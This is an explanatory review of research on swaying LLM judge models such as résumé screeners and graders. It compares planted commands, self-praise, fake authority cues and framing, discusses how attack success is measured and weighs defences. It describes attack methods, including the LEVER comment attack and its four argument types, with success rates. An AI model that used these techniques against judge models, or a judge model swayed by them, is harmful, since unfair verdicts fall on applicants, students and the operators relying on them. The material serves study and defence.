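# Swaying a Language Model's Judgment with Claims and Framing Instead of Commands

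## Commands, claims and framing in the text a language model judges

A judge model is a language model that an operator asks to score, rank, compare or decide on a piece of text. Its output is called a verdict. Employers use judge models to sort job applicants, schools use them to mark answers, and companies use them to route customer complaints. The text often comes from someone with a stake in the verdict, such as the applicant who wrote the résumé or the student who wrote the answer. Some of these writers add lines intended for the model. A line may be a command, such as an instruction to award full marks, or it may contain no command and only make a claim or present a known fact more favorably.

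### How a judge model reaches a verdict

The operator, meaning the employer, school or company that runs the system, writes the instructions. These state the task and usually include a rubric, which lists what counts and how the model should score it. Software then extracts the text from the submitted document and adds it after the instructions, and the model receives both as one prompt. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes a prompt as an instruction combined with data. Problems arise when the data comes from an outsider. In the résumé screener described in *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026), the operator's instructions tell the model to score the candidate from 0 to 100 on demonstrated skills, experience and credentials. The candidate's text follows, and the model returns a score and a recommendation.

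The type of verdict varies between experiments. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, gave judge models a mathematics problem with a proposed solution and asked for a mark from 0 to 5. They also had the models compare two solutions and choose the better one or declare a tie. They presented each pair in both orders, because judge models tend to favour the solution in a particular position. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, asked for a strict ranking of ten résumés.

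A newer kind of system returns a typed answer, one in a fixed form with no prose around it. The best-known example is TypeSafe's Jev, which entered early access on 15 September 2026, according to *Typed Decision Models* (2026). Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Decision*, describe its three answer types. Jev can return the probability of "yes", which the application reads as a yes above 0.5, pick one option from a list and give a probability for each, or return a position on a scale, which the application rounds to the nearest level. The operator has some choice among these, since the same yes-or-no judgment fits all three forms, as *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out. TypeSafe describes Jev as "neither small nor an LLM", while Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JevAdvBench*, class typed decision models as a new kind of language model. Either way, outside text enters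 the decision just as it does in a screener built on a chatbot.

The résumé can change the screening model's verdict because the verdict is supposed to depend on it. It is the model's only source of information about the applicant, and a model that gave it no weight would score everyone the same. The operator wants the text to affect the score only through the qualifications it reports. But the model computes its answer from every sentence in the prompt, and nothing marks how much weight each sentence deserves.

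Barach argues that an order in a candidate's text can work only if some of that text reaches the part of the prompt that the model treats as instructions. A lie about a degree doesn't have to, because the model evaluates it as data, as the operator intended. Barach therefore leaves visible false claims out of the defence's scope, as a problem of truthfulness. Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, distinguish attackers who can only submit text for judgment, called content authors, from those who can access the operator's own template. Applicants and students are content authors in this sense.

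### One résumé, four added lines

Suppose a résumé for a data engineering job shows six years of relevant work, a fourteen-month gap between two positions, and a statistics course completed during the gap. We make four copies of the résumé and add one line to each.

| Added line | Kind of text | Does it order anything? | Does it add a fact? | Would it be relevant if true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A demand that the model rate the applicant highly | Command injection | Yes | No | An order is neither true nor false |
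| A statement that the applicant is outstanding | Claim (self-praise) | No | No, only an opinion | Yes, but it brings no evidence |
| A professional certificate that the applicant never earned | Claim that is also an authority cue | No | Yes, a false one | Yes |
| A sentence that presents the gap as a period of training | Framing | No | No, the résumé already lists the gap and the course | The facts are relevant; the reading of them may be fair or strained |

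**Command injection** is an instruction to the model, placed in the material it is judging. An order to award a high score contains no information about the applicant, so no sensible reading of the rubric gives it any weight.

A **claim** asserts something without giving an order. Baxi and colleagues tested one sentence of praise and one command, similar to the first two lines in the table, and called both "prompt injection". That label is common in the literature, but it obscures a real difference. An employer does want outstanding applicants, so the praise is at least relevant, though anyone can write it. Wang and colleagues call such messages "cheap talk", a term from game theory for messages that take no effort to send and that nobody can verify. A rational receiver ignores them when the sender's interests differ enough from its own.

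The certificate is a harder case. It is an **authority cue**, a claim that an expert, institution, citation or credential stands behind the text. If the certificate were real, the applicant would deserve a better score, so a judge model that raises the score has applied the rubric correctly to false information. Only a check with the issuing body would expose the error. Authority cues can also be vaguer. One of the lines that Hwang and colleagues inserted into faulty solutions stated that a mathematics expert had validated the work. The named source also seems to matter. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), which tested judges that inspect the record of another AI agent's work, cues had the largest effect when they cited a domain expert and the smallest when they cited an earlier model judge. A cue that stated a finding as true also influenced the judge far more than one that asked it to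 check.

Attackers can also use false authority to support a command. Hu and colleagues based one attack on a forged administrator's notice, which they rightly classify as a command because the notice contains instructions for the model.

**Framing** is wording that changes how known facts are read without adding or altering a fact. *Framing Matters* (2026) uses much the same definition, taken from research on human decisions, and criticizes work on language models because it tends to confuse framing with persuasion or with changes to the facts. This confusion is easy to fall into by accident. If the applicant wrote that they spent the fourteen months caring for a sick parent, the line would add a new fact, possibly true and possibly relevant, and so would no longer be framing.

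Wang and colleagues count a fact about the case as new if the record neither states nor strictly implies it. They define a fact-invariant comment as a remark appended to the case that adds no new facts, contradicts nothing in the record, leaves the question unchanged, commands no answer and claims no official standing. It may still include general knowledge and interpretation. In one of their examples, from November 2026, Jev (version 1.13.0) rated a sarcastic film review on a scale from 0 to 4. When two outside comments interpreted a mocking phrase in the review as praise, the rating of the unchanged review rose from 0.50 to 2.01, which moved the verdict from negative to neutral.

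An applicant can print any of the four kinds of line in plain sight or hide it in white text. Zhang and colleagues found hidden insertions in about 1% of nearly 200,000 real résumés. They report that more than 90% of those insertions contained no explicit instruction. These consisted of things like skill lists and invented experience, which are claims, or at least fragments of them.

### Three measures, and why success rates rarely compare

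The simplest measure is the **score shift**, the change in the judge's score when someone adds a claim to the text without changing its substance. A **flip** is a correct decision that becomes wrong after the addition. The **attack success rate** is the share of attempts that produce the result the attacker wanted. Each study uses its own definition of success.

An invented example shows how that definition affects which changes count as flips. Five applicants with scores of 50, 58, 64, 67 and 82 out of 100 add the same sentence of self-praise. Their scores rise to 53, 69, 71, 74 and 84, which are shifts of 3, 11, 7, 7 and 2 points, or 6 on average. The screener advances anyone who reaches 70, so the third and fourth applicants now get through. Suppose a careful human reader would have rejected the first three and advanced the last two. The third applicant's new verdict is then a flip. The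 fourth applicant's is not, because the screener had wrongly rejected that person and the self-praise moved it to the right verdict for a bad reason.

Four studies use different rules to decide whether an attack succeeded. Barach counts a success if the model follows a planted command, if the score rises by more than 10 points, or if the verdict improves to the most favourable class. Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, sort résumés into three levels of match and count any rise in level. Hu and colleagues attack only decisions that the model initially got right, and count those that become wrong. Hwang and colleagues check whether the average score over a set of problems rises.

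| Rule | Successes in the example | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues: the average score rises | 1 of 1 set | 100% |
| Barach: a rise of more than 10 points, or promotion to the top verdict | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| Mu and colleagues: the verdict rises a level | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| Hu and colleagues: a correct decision turns wrong | 1 of 4 | 25% |

The same ten scores yield anything from 25% to 100%, which can mislead readers of the literature. For example, Hwang and colleagues report that one persuasion technique raised scores in 23 of 24 cases. Each case is one judge model's average score on one benchmark (the four judges were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two sizes of Qwen 2.5), so the figure does not mean that 96% of the faulty solutions got a higher score.

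Planted orders can also shift a model's probabilities while changing hardly any of its decisions. In *Decision Hijacking*, Wu and Lim (2026) planted orders in 510 cases in which Jev 1.13.0 had to choose an agent's next action. The probability of the attacker's chosen action rose by 0.043 on average, but Jev selected that action in only 9 cases, or 1.8%. Reporting only the rise in probability would give a rather different impression from reporting how often Jev selected the action.

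The number of tries matters at least as much as the definition. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine an earlier study of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules. The study compared one method's single output per request with the best of 392 outputs from another. If an attempt works 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%, so the second method could look far stronger without being any better. Hu and colleagues measured this effect on Jev 1.13.0 in September 2026, using the same 465 pairings of question and attack for each test. A single proposed edit flipped 13.1% of the decisions, and a full search that learned from Jev's answers flipped 43.2%.

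The form of the verdict can also affect how often an attack succeeds. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested Jev 1.14 on text that ended with a note to the evaluator. The attack succeeded 23.3% of the time when Jev chose between two answers and 4.9% when it worked through a checklist. For d1, another model in the same test, the success rate was higher with the checklist, rising from 4.2% to 9.6%, so the Jev result may not mean that checklists are safer in general.

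The effect of self-praise on a ranking depends on the competition. When Baxi and colleagues put one résumé with a self-praising sentence among nine equally qualified ones, it moved up in 86.2% of rounds with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge. In a pool of stronger and weaker applicants, a weaker applicant with the same sentence moved up in 41.0%.

Studies also differ in what they let the attacker write. Wang and colleagues compared their attack, which may use only fact-invariant comments, with an older one, JevOut, which may invent facts. Counting every success, JevOut overturned 56.6% of Jev's correct decisions and the newer attack 34.7%. After an independent check excluded successes whose added text broke the rules on new facts and commands, the rates fell to 10.9% for JevOut and 30.1% for the newer attack.

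A few rates are weak evidence about real models. Barach reports that hidden orders manipulated an undefended screener in all 72 test cases, but the screener was a simulation with a built-in rule to obey such orders. Barach acknowledges this and says that the ranking of the defences, rather than the rates, should carry over. Results from real models also contain some noise. Jev sometimes gives different answers to identical requests, so when Wu and Lim tested optimised attacks, they counted a success only if at least three of five repeat calls chose the attacker's target.

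People disagree about when a changed verdict is wrong, since a judge model that accepts a plausible certificate has arguably done what the operator asked. They also disagree about how strongly claims and framing sway a model compared with direct commands. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) found that narrative wording had almost no effect on eight language models' rule-bound decisions about loans, medical triage and academic appeals, whereas Hu and colleagues found that flawed arguments misled Jev nearly as often as direct commands did. People also dispute whether a defence such as the instruction hierarchy, which ranks whose instructions a model should follow, can help against a sentence that contains no instruction.

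## Three views of what goes wrong

Researchers explain a swayed verdict in three ways. Some see a security fault, in which outside text reached a part of the input that the model treats as instructions. Others blame the model's poor judgment. Still others think the problem starts earlier, when an operator lets an interested party's unverifiable claims count toward the verdict at all. The three groups propose different fixes and even disagree about which verdicts need fixing.

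### Outside text in the instruction channel

The injection view starts with how software assembles a prompt. As Barach recounts, Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023 that applications blur the line between data and instructions when they mix retrieved material with the operator's text. Outsiders can then steer the application through whatever it reads. Hiring is an unusually clear example because the applicant supplies the whole document that the assessor reads.

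Barach reduces the weakness to one condition. Divide the prompt into an instruction region I, which belongs to the operator, and a data region D, which holds the candidate's text. An injection requires some piece of text t for which

t ⊆ candidate text and t ⊆ I

The condition is that part of what the candidate wrote has ended up among the instructions. It holds from the start if nothing marks where the operator's text ends and the résumé begins. The weakness exists even without white lettering or hidden metadata, which only keep a human reader from noticing the text.

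Two kinds of defence follow from this view. A filter deletes commands, but its author has to anticipate every version, and an attacker can keep rewording them indefinitely. Channel separation marks the candidate's text as data that the model must not follow. If this works, no candidate text can enter I, however it is worded. Barach's tests on a simulated screener favour separation for this reason.

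This is also a good argument for keeping the problem narrow. An operator can control where text sits in a prompt without knowing whether it is true, for example whether the applicant really led a team of twelve. Honest applicants lose nothing either, since the aim is to give a résumé with a planted command the same score it would have had without one. Barach gives more importance to false alarms than to any other detection measure, because a false alarm affects a real applicant. A defence that tried to discount boasting would have to separate empty boasts from accurate ones, and it would sometimes get them wrong.

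Barach's threat model therefore excludes visible false claims, along with attacks on the model's weights or hosting and unfair scoring by the operator. Separation cannot stop visible false claims because, in the simulated screener, everything inside the data region goes into a merit score.

Barach takes such claims seriously and notes, drawing on Zhang and colleagues' large study of real résumés, that invented qualifications can work more reliably than planted commands. Many screening systems first extract fields such as years of experience and score only those fields, which can hold a false number but usually not a command. Barach lists fabricated qualifications as future work and says they call for verification.

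The boundary does not fall exactly between commands and claims, though, because ResumeShield, Barach's defence, removes all hidden text, including false qualifications in white lettering. It leaves visible lies in place. A visible command to the screening system would embarrass the applicant in front of any human reader, but a visible boast looks normal on a résumé. On the injection view, employers should keep checking for false claims, as they did with forged diplomas long before they had language models.

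### A judge that overvalues the wrong cues

On the bias view, the central failure is that a judge model gives a wrong answer extra marks because the answer came with a compliment. The fault is in the judge, and channel separation does nothing to correct it.

Hwang and colleagues tested judge models on mathematics because persuasive language doesn't change whether a solution is correct. They argue that a fair judge should give the same score with or without such language, or ideally notice the attempt to persuade and penalise it. In their August 2025 study, they added seven appeals, drawn from Aristotle's division of persuasion into logic, emotion and character, to faulty solutions. All 14 judge models, including GPT-4o, were susceptible to some degree. The researchers also suggest why a model might respond to each appeal.

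| Appeal | What the writer invokes | Suggested reason that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The judge's supposed earlier verdicts | The judge favours coherence with them |
| Majority | Wide agreement | Consensus serves as a shortcut to correctness |
| Flattery | The judge's expertise | Models learn to imitate human conversation |
| Reciprocity | The writer's effort | Conversation teaches norms of fair exchange |
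| Pity | Difficult circumstances | Human dialogue teaches leniency |
| Authority | An expert's approval | Signs of expertise stand in for correctness |
| Identity | The judge's role as a defender of logic | Agreement looks like part of the role |

The right-hand column is conjecture, since the experiments measured scores and not causes, but the general idea is plausible. Models learn from human writing, where some of these cues do accompany good work. Carefully researched articles tend to have references, and experts endorse sound results more often than unsound ones. A model that has learned to associate references with good work will do so even when a reference is invented.

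Fabricated citations were among the first cues researchers tested. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, credit Chen and colleagues (2024) with showing that they could disrupt a model's judgment. Koo and colleagues had found a similar problem with majority opinion in 2023. But as Hwang and colleagues point out, much of the early work put the misleading cue in the evaluation instructions, where an applicant or student cannot write. They put all seven appeals in the answer instead.

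Ye and colleagues turned the idea of bias into something measurable. Let I be the judge's instructions, Q the question and R the response. They make a change g that should leave the correctness and meaning of the response intact, such as adding a fake book reference, and compare two verdicts:

y = judge(I, Q, R) and ŷ = judge(I, Q, g(R))

If y and ŷ differ, the study treats this as a sign of bias. A model can also give different answers to identical requests, so the study repeats the unaltered comparison to get a baseline. GPT-4o, one of the six judges from 2024 in the study, made the same choice 92.5% of the time when nothing had changed and 78.7% of the time when a fake authority had been added to one answer. Quotations and book references affected the judges more than web addresses did.

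The best reason to blame the judge may be that none of this requires an attacker. Ye and colleagues list twelve biases, including preferences for answers in a certain position, for longer answers and for the judge's own writing. A judge with these biases would treat people unfairly even if everyone were honest. For example, a student who happens to cite a textbook could score higher than a classmate whose answer is equally correct, and keeping commands out of the prompt wouldn't prevent that.

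The judge's explanation may not reveal the problem either. *Justice or Prejudice?* describes judges that openly preferred answers with citations, but also judges that scored revised answers higher without mentioning the revision. *The Silent Judge* (2025) measures how often a verdict shifts when researchers swap the labels on two answers, and how often the judge names the label as a reason. Crediting an answer to an expert swayed GPT-4o more than crediting it to a human. Recent dates also helped. On LitBench, a collection of creative writing, the shift toward work labelled 2025 over work labelled 1950 was 16% for GPT-4o and 4% for Gemini.

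Ye and colleagues trace some of these habits to people, who also let emotion affect their judgments, and ask whether models should imitate human thinking this closely. They want bias to be acceptably small rather than expecting perfect objectivity. Their suggestions include protective wording in the judge's instructions, step-by-step reasoning and a separate check for bias. But when Hwang and colleagues asked a judge to reason step by step, the appeals tended to gain influence because the judge worked them into its justification. They leave open whether training could teach a judge to discount such appeals. Anyone could test this with the same measurement, by holding the substance fixed and comparing how often the appeals change the verdict before and after training.

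### Praise that nobody can check

Even a judge without these habits would have to decide how much weight to give an applicant's self-praise. Wang and colleagues use the theory of cheap talk to argue that it deserves none.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. A rational receiver allows for the sender's motives. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the sender effectively reports only a range that contains the truth. More information gets through when the two sides' preferences are closer.

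Wolitzky (2024) works through a standard case in *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture slides, which we restate here for a job applicant. The applicant's quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The employer wants to give a score equal to the true quality, and the applicant wants a score higher by an amount b. Precise reports fail because everyone would exaggerate. A coarse report of "low" or "high" can still work if an applicant on the boundary is indifferent between the two, which puts the boundary at 1/2 − 2b.

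If b = 0.1, the boundary is at 0.3. The employer gives a score of 0.15 to applicants who report "low" and 0.65 to those who report "high", which are the average qualities of the two groups. An applicant of quality 0.3 would like a score of 0.4, and both scores miss it by 0.25. Applicants below the boundary prefer the low score and those above it prefer the high one, so applicants honestly report which group they are in. At b = 0.25, the boundary reaches zero and the report conveys no information.

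Most applicants' interests are further from the employer's than this, since they want to get through regardless of their quality. Wolitzky notes that when a sender always prefers a yes to a no, no equilibrium conveys any information. Suppose one form of words improved an applicant's chances. Every applicant would use it, because anyone can say it freely, and it would no longer help the employer tell them apart. Economists call the result a babbling equilibrium.

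Bayes' rule shows how much praise is worth before that happens. Suppose that 30% of applicants are strong. If a share s of the strong applicants and a share w of the weak ones praise themselves, then

P(strong | praise) = 0.3s / (0.3s + 0.7w)

Out of 100 applicants, 30 are strong and 70 are weak, which gives the following results.

| Who praises themselves | Strong, with praise | Weak, with praise | Chance of being strong, with praise | Chance of being strong, without it |
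|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30 | 70 | 30% | No such applicants |
| 90% of the strong, 60% of the weak | 27 | 42 | about 39% | about 10% |
| 90% of both groups | 27 | 63 | 30% | 30% |

When everyone praises themselves, the employer learns nothing from it and should stay at 30%. In the second row, praise is weak evidence, and a rational employer should raise the estimate to 27/69, or about 39%. But this is hard to sustain if nothing discourages applicants from praising themselves. A weak applicant who leaves praise out looks 10% likely to be strong, and adding one sentence of it would raise that to 39%. As more weak applicants add the sentence, it becomes weaker evidence, and it stops being evidence once they use it as often as strong applicants do.

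Praise stays informative only if something holds weak applicants back. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, considers three possible deterrents: penalties after an audit, the effort of falsifying a record, and reluctance to lie. Even with these deterrents, nearly everyone exaggerates, but the receiver expects this and adjusts for it. Senders at the lower end reveal their quality through the size of their exaggeration, while those at the top bunch together on the highest claims. Honest senders are at a disadvantage, because a receiver who expects inflation will read a modest, accurate claim as coming from someone worse. As the deterrents weaken, more senders bunch together and the receiver learns less from their claims. The second row of the table could last if weak applicants faced deterrents like those in Kartik's model.

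Cheap talk can also be informative when the sender has nothing to gain by lying. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller with two goods truthfully says which is better, and the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The seller earns the same from either good, so has no reason to lie. An applicant who says which of two equally attractive jobs suits them better may be believable for the same reason. Wolitzky cautions that such results may not hold if the sender's preferences change slightly.

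The outcome is very different when the sender can withhold facts but cannot lie. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modeled this with a salesman whose claims about a product must be true, perhaps because the buyer can test them or because the law punishes false advertising. The buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman leaves out, so in equilibrium the salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase.

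For example, suppose job applicants can withhold an exam score but not alter it, and an employer treats those who withhold it as average. Everyone above average then has a reason to reveal their score, which lowers the average among the rest. The best of those who remain now want to reveal theirs too, and this continues until the employer takes silence to mean the worst score. Milgrom also considered a buyer with time for only a few facts. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the weakest of those shown. A one-page résumé with checkable entries is similar. The applicant is as self-interested as in the cheap-talk case, but the employer learns a great deal because the applicant cannot make things up.

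Wang and colleagues apply this contrast to models that act as judges. They divide the sources in a case into those with authority to supply or change its facts and those without it, such as an anonymous commenter. They define a changed decision as legitimate only if it results from an authorised source changing the facts. An anonymous comment therefore cannot legitimately change the decision, even if it is persuasive or true.

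They ignore content partly for practical reasons. A comment with no command or false statement looks like any harmless opinion, so a filter has nothing to catch. And if a model reads the comment in order to discount it, an attacker can try different wordings until one works. Their defence, the Provenance Gate, relies on the decision the model reaches without the unauthorised text. They accept that this also blocks corrections from outsiders who have spotted a real mistake, and recommend sending these through an authorised reviewer.

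### Where the three views part

The answers below apply each view's reasoning to the four lines added to the data engineer's résumé, showing where the views overlap and differ.

| Added line | Injection view | Bias view | Provenance view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A demand for a high rating | An attack; keep it out of the instructions | It should not move the score | No weight |
| Visible self-praise | Outside the problem | It should not move the score | No weight |
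| A visible false certificate | A lie for the employer to check | No bias if a real one would deserve the points | No weight until a trusted source confirms it |
| The gap presented as training | Outside the problem | It should not move the score, since the facts are the same | No weight for the interpretation |

The certificate raises the question of whether a judge errs when it believes a plausible lie. In Barach's view, the screener has done its job and someone else has to catch the lie. The test in *Justice or Prejudice?* doesn't settle this, because it requires an alteration that leaves the response's quality unchanged, and a new qualification changes the applicant's case. Wang and colleagues would not let the qualification change the decision until an authorised source had supplied it, even if the applicant had earned it.

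The views disagree about how much weight a judge should give self-praise. Hwang and colleagues can require that it not shift the judgment at all, because their judges have the whole solution and can check it. An employer's judge model has little besides the applicant's own account. If 90% of strong applicants and 60% of weak ones praise themselves, a judge that sees self-praise is right to raise its estimate that an applicant is strong from 30% to 39%, although a strict test for changed verdicts would record this as bias. Someone who holds the provenance view can reply that the 39% won't hold once weak applicants notice the advantage and more of them praise themselves. How soon that happens depends on how quickly applicants notice and how much a false boast hurts them, which can't be learned by studying the language model.

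The provenance view has its own difficulty with résumés. Wang and colleagues assume a trusted record with labelled comments attached, as in a customer-support ticket, and say their defence does not cover unlabelled text inside the record. A résumé has one author, who has an interest in every line, and an employer who gave that author no weight would have to disregard the whole document. Someone has to separate the entries the employer will provisionally accept from the interpretation and praise around them. This requires reading the content, which Wang and colleagues hoped to avoid.

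The three views also differ on whether better judges would solve the problem. The bias view holds that training should shrink the effect of claims and framing, and that a careful judge should be able to read an appeal without being swayed by it. Wang and colleagues doubt that any judge can safely read text that an opponent has optimised against it. Barach requires only that the model not follow orders found in the data. Training a judge to discount appeals, then letting attackers search for new wordings against it, could help decide between the first two positions. If the judge's verdicts held, there would be much less reason to discard the outsider's text.

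## When a changed verdict is a wrong verdict

A library fines people for returning books late and uses a judge model to settle disputes. Its rules count a book as returned once staff scan it. One book was due on a Friday. The borrower dropped it into the return box at nine that evening, after closing time, and staff scanned it on Saturday morning. The model rules that the book was late. Then someone adds a comment to the file, and the model rules that it was on time.

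Whether the model has made a mistake depends on the comment. If the comment truthfully reported that staff had already scanned the book on Friday night, the new verdict would be right. If it only argued that dropping a book in the box should be good enough, the library would still want the old verdict. An experiment that counts every changed verdict as a successful attack mixes these two cases. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues criticized earlier attacks on Jev, the typed decision model, for this and proposed a way to separate the cases without judging whether the new verdict is right.

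### Rule, facts and decision

They treat a correct decision as the result of applying a rule to the facts:

D* = R(F)

R is the rule set by the operator's question, including the possible answers and the test for choosing between them. F is the facts of the case, which come from the record and from anyone the operator has authorised to change it. D* is the correct decision. In the library's case, R is the scanning rule, F includes the Saturday scan, and D* is "late".

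On the provenance view, the verdict can legitimately change only because of an authorised change to the facts, such as a librarian's correction of the scan time. Wang and colleagues call any other change a manipulation.

To show that a manipulated verdict is wrong, Wang and colleagues also need fact-invariant comments, which add no fact about the case, and a model that decided correctly before anyone commented. The comments then leave F unchanged, and R is unchanged because the operator is still asking the same question. D* follows from R and F, so it is unchanged too. If the model now gives a different decision, we can conclude that it is wrong without evaluating the argument that changed its answer.

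A manipulated verdict is certain to be wrong only if the model's original verdict was correct, so Wang and colleagues attacked only correct decisions. Suppose the model had first ruled, wrongly, that the book was on time, and a commenter pointed to the Saturday scan in the record. If the model switched to "late", the switch would count as manipulation under the definition, even though the new verdict was right.

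### Same problem, same answer

The argument relies on invariance, the principle that a rational decision maker gives the same answer to the same problem however it is described. People often violate this principle. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Of these students, 72% chose the certain option. A second group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, and only 22% chose the certain option when it was described as 400 people dying, although that is the same outcome as saving 200.

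Framing sways experts too. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman describe a choice between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. When the figures gave survival rates, 18% of respondents favoured radiation, which carries no immediate risk of death. When the same figures appeared as death rates, 44% did. The effect was as large among experienced physicians as among patients. Tversky and Kahneman count two descriptions as the same problem if the decision maker would see them that way on reflection.

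The psychologists Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* that a framing effect is an error only if the listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice of words. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of ground beef labelled "75% lean". The label may imply that beef is usually fattier, so a shopper who rates this beef above beef labelled "25% fat" could be drawing a sensible conclusion.

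A comment on a case might leak information in the same way. If only borrowers with a good case bothered to argue, arguing would be weak evidence in their favour. Wang and colleagues avoid this by assuming an adversary who would argue for the wrong verdict regardless, so the existence of a comment is no evidence for the borrower. This was true of their experiment, because every comment came from an attack. It would be less true of a comment thread with mostly honest contributors, but even there the inference adds nothing when the record already settles the question, as the library's record of when staff scanned the book does.

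### Four ways to argue over unchanged facts

A language model that has to argue for a wrong decision readily makes up facts. Wang and colleagues therefore gave their writer model four kinds of argument that don't require made-up facts, adapted from theories of how people attack one another's reasoning. In the library dispute, each kind could support a verdict of "on time".

| Kind of argument | What it does | How it might go for the library book |
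|---|---|---|
| Rereading the evidence | Changes what a known fact seems to imply | The Saturday scan tells us when staff emptied the box and little about the borrower |
| Adding an inference | Supplies a step or exception that leads elsewhere | A book left in the library's own box on the due date deserves an exception |
| Reinterpreting the criterion | Offers another reading of the test | The scanning rule exists to stop people keeping books, so its purpose should guide its use |
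| Favouring an alternative | Makes the wrong answer look more natural | "On time" suits a book that was on library premises on Friday better than "late" does |

None of these remarks changes what happened. Someone could sincerely believe any of them.

Before a comment reached Jev, a separate model call checked that it was fact-invariant. The checker was given the record, the question and the comments, but not the correct decision, the attacker's goal or Jev's responses, so it couldn't favour comments that worked. In a trial on 30 labelled comments, it rejected all 20 that broke the rules and three of the ten that didn't.

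An example from economics shows why a new reading of old facts can be persuasive. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, imagine an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor starts by considering every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. If one rate governs all five companies, the investor estimates the sixth company's chance of success at (3 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 57%. The entrepreneur then suggests that things changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. This raises the estimate to (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%.

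Even if the investor's original reading was true, the entrepreneur's version fits the history better. The chance of that exact run of results is 1/60 (1.7%) under a single success rate and 1/12 (8.3%) if the rate changed when the entrepreneur says it did. An investor who adopts whichever explanation fits best will adopt the wrong one, and checking the facts won't help because they are all correct. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that the investor doesn't allow for the entrepreneur's freedom to choose an explanation after seeing the results, and an investor who did would be harder to fool.

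### What the comments did to Jev

Wang and colleagues tested their attack, LEVER, on Jev 1.13.0 with 100 cases from each of three public benchmarks. Jev answered 220 of the 300 correctly without comments, and 216 of those were still correct when the attack began. The attacker could add up to ten short comments, all labelled as external, and could query Jev up to 100 times per case. The researchers excluded near-ties by counting a flip only if the answer went past the boundary by at least a tenth of the scale. A different model, GPT-6.1 Sol, then checked the successful comments again for new facts and other violations.

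| Task | Correct decisions attacked | Flipped | Flipped, and passed the second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 91 | 20 (22.0%) | 16 (17.6%) |
| Judgments about long narratives (MuSR) | 67 | 44 (65.7%) | 40 (59.7%) |
| Film review ratings (SST-5) | 58 | 11 (19.0%) | 9 (15.5%) |
| All | 216 | 75 (34.7%) | 65 (30.1%) |

Random variation accounts for very little of this. Repeating a request flipped 1.4% of decisions, and 72 of the 75 successful flips recurred in all five repeat queries. Without the margin rule, the flip rate would rise to 44.9%, mostly because many film ratings moved just outside the correct range.

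The model is clearly weakest on the narratives, which include murder mysteries where it has to weigh many details at once. Wang and colleagues think comments work best when the question leaves the most unstated. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) tested Jev on safety decisions such as phishing detection and also found that its robustness depends on the task.

Stating a wrong answer as an opinion, without an argument, changed half of the narrative decisions and none of the yes-or-no ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that arguments can change decisions that opinions can't. This may be right, but each case had only one attempt with an opinion and many with arguments.

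Jev was the most resistant of the six models tested. The attack flipped 15% to 31% of its correct decisions, compared with 47% to 67% for the other five models on the same cases. Those five were fairly small models that the researchers ran on their own hardware, the largest with about nine billion parameters. The model that wrote the comments, Gemma4-12B, was also fairly small. When GPT-6 Luna wrote them instead, the rate of flips that passed the second check rose from 34% to 58% on a subset of 59 cases, so an attacker with a stronger model could probably flip considerably more decisions than the main results show.

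Reinterpreting the criterion was the most effective kind of argument. Its average gain was two to four times that of any other kind, and it accounted for 62% of the successes that needed only one comment. But the attack still worked without it. LEVER flipped 15 of 58 decisions with criterion arguments removed, compared with 20 with all four kinds, a difference that could be chance. Removing all four kinds and asking the writer for whatever seemed persuasive reduced the flips from 21 to 5 out of 59. The writer went back to inventing facts, which the checker rejected.

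Two graduate students who were not involved in the study then reviewed 30 random successes without knowing which attack had produced them. The two never agreed that a LEVER success contained a new fact. In three of the 30, at least one student flagged some violation. So the claim that these comments add no facts looks well supported.

### JevOut and facts that may not matter

Two months earlier, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) had used a looser standard in *JevOut*. Their added sentences could contain new facts as long as the original answer remained the only correct one. With up to 64 attempts per decision, they redirected 312 of 508 correct decisions by Jev 1.13.0 (61.4%) to a wrong answer they had picked in advance. For one question, which called for a definition in climate ethics, the added sentence discussed consequences for later generations. Jev went from choosing the correct option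 with a probability of 0.97 to choosing a wrong one with a probability of 0.54.

Xu and colleagues had three people review 250 successes from Jev and three other systems, without telling them which additions had worked. By majority vote, the reviewers judged that 229 were natural, left the right answer unchanged and introduced no decisive new evidence. But when Wang and colleagues ran the same attack on their three benchmarks, only 24 of the 125 successes passed their check, and 99 were found to contain new facts.

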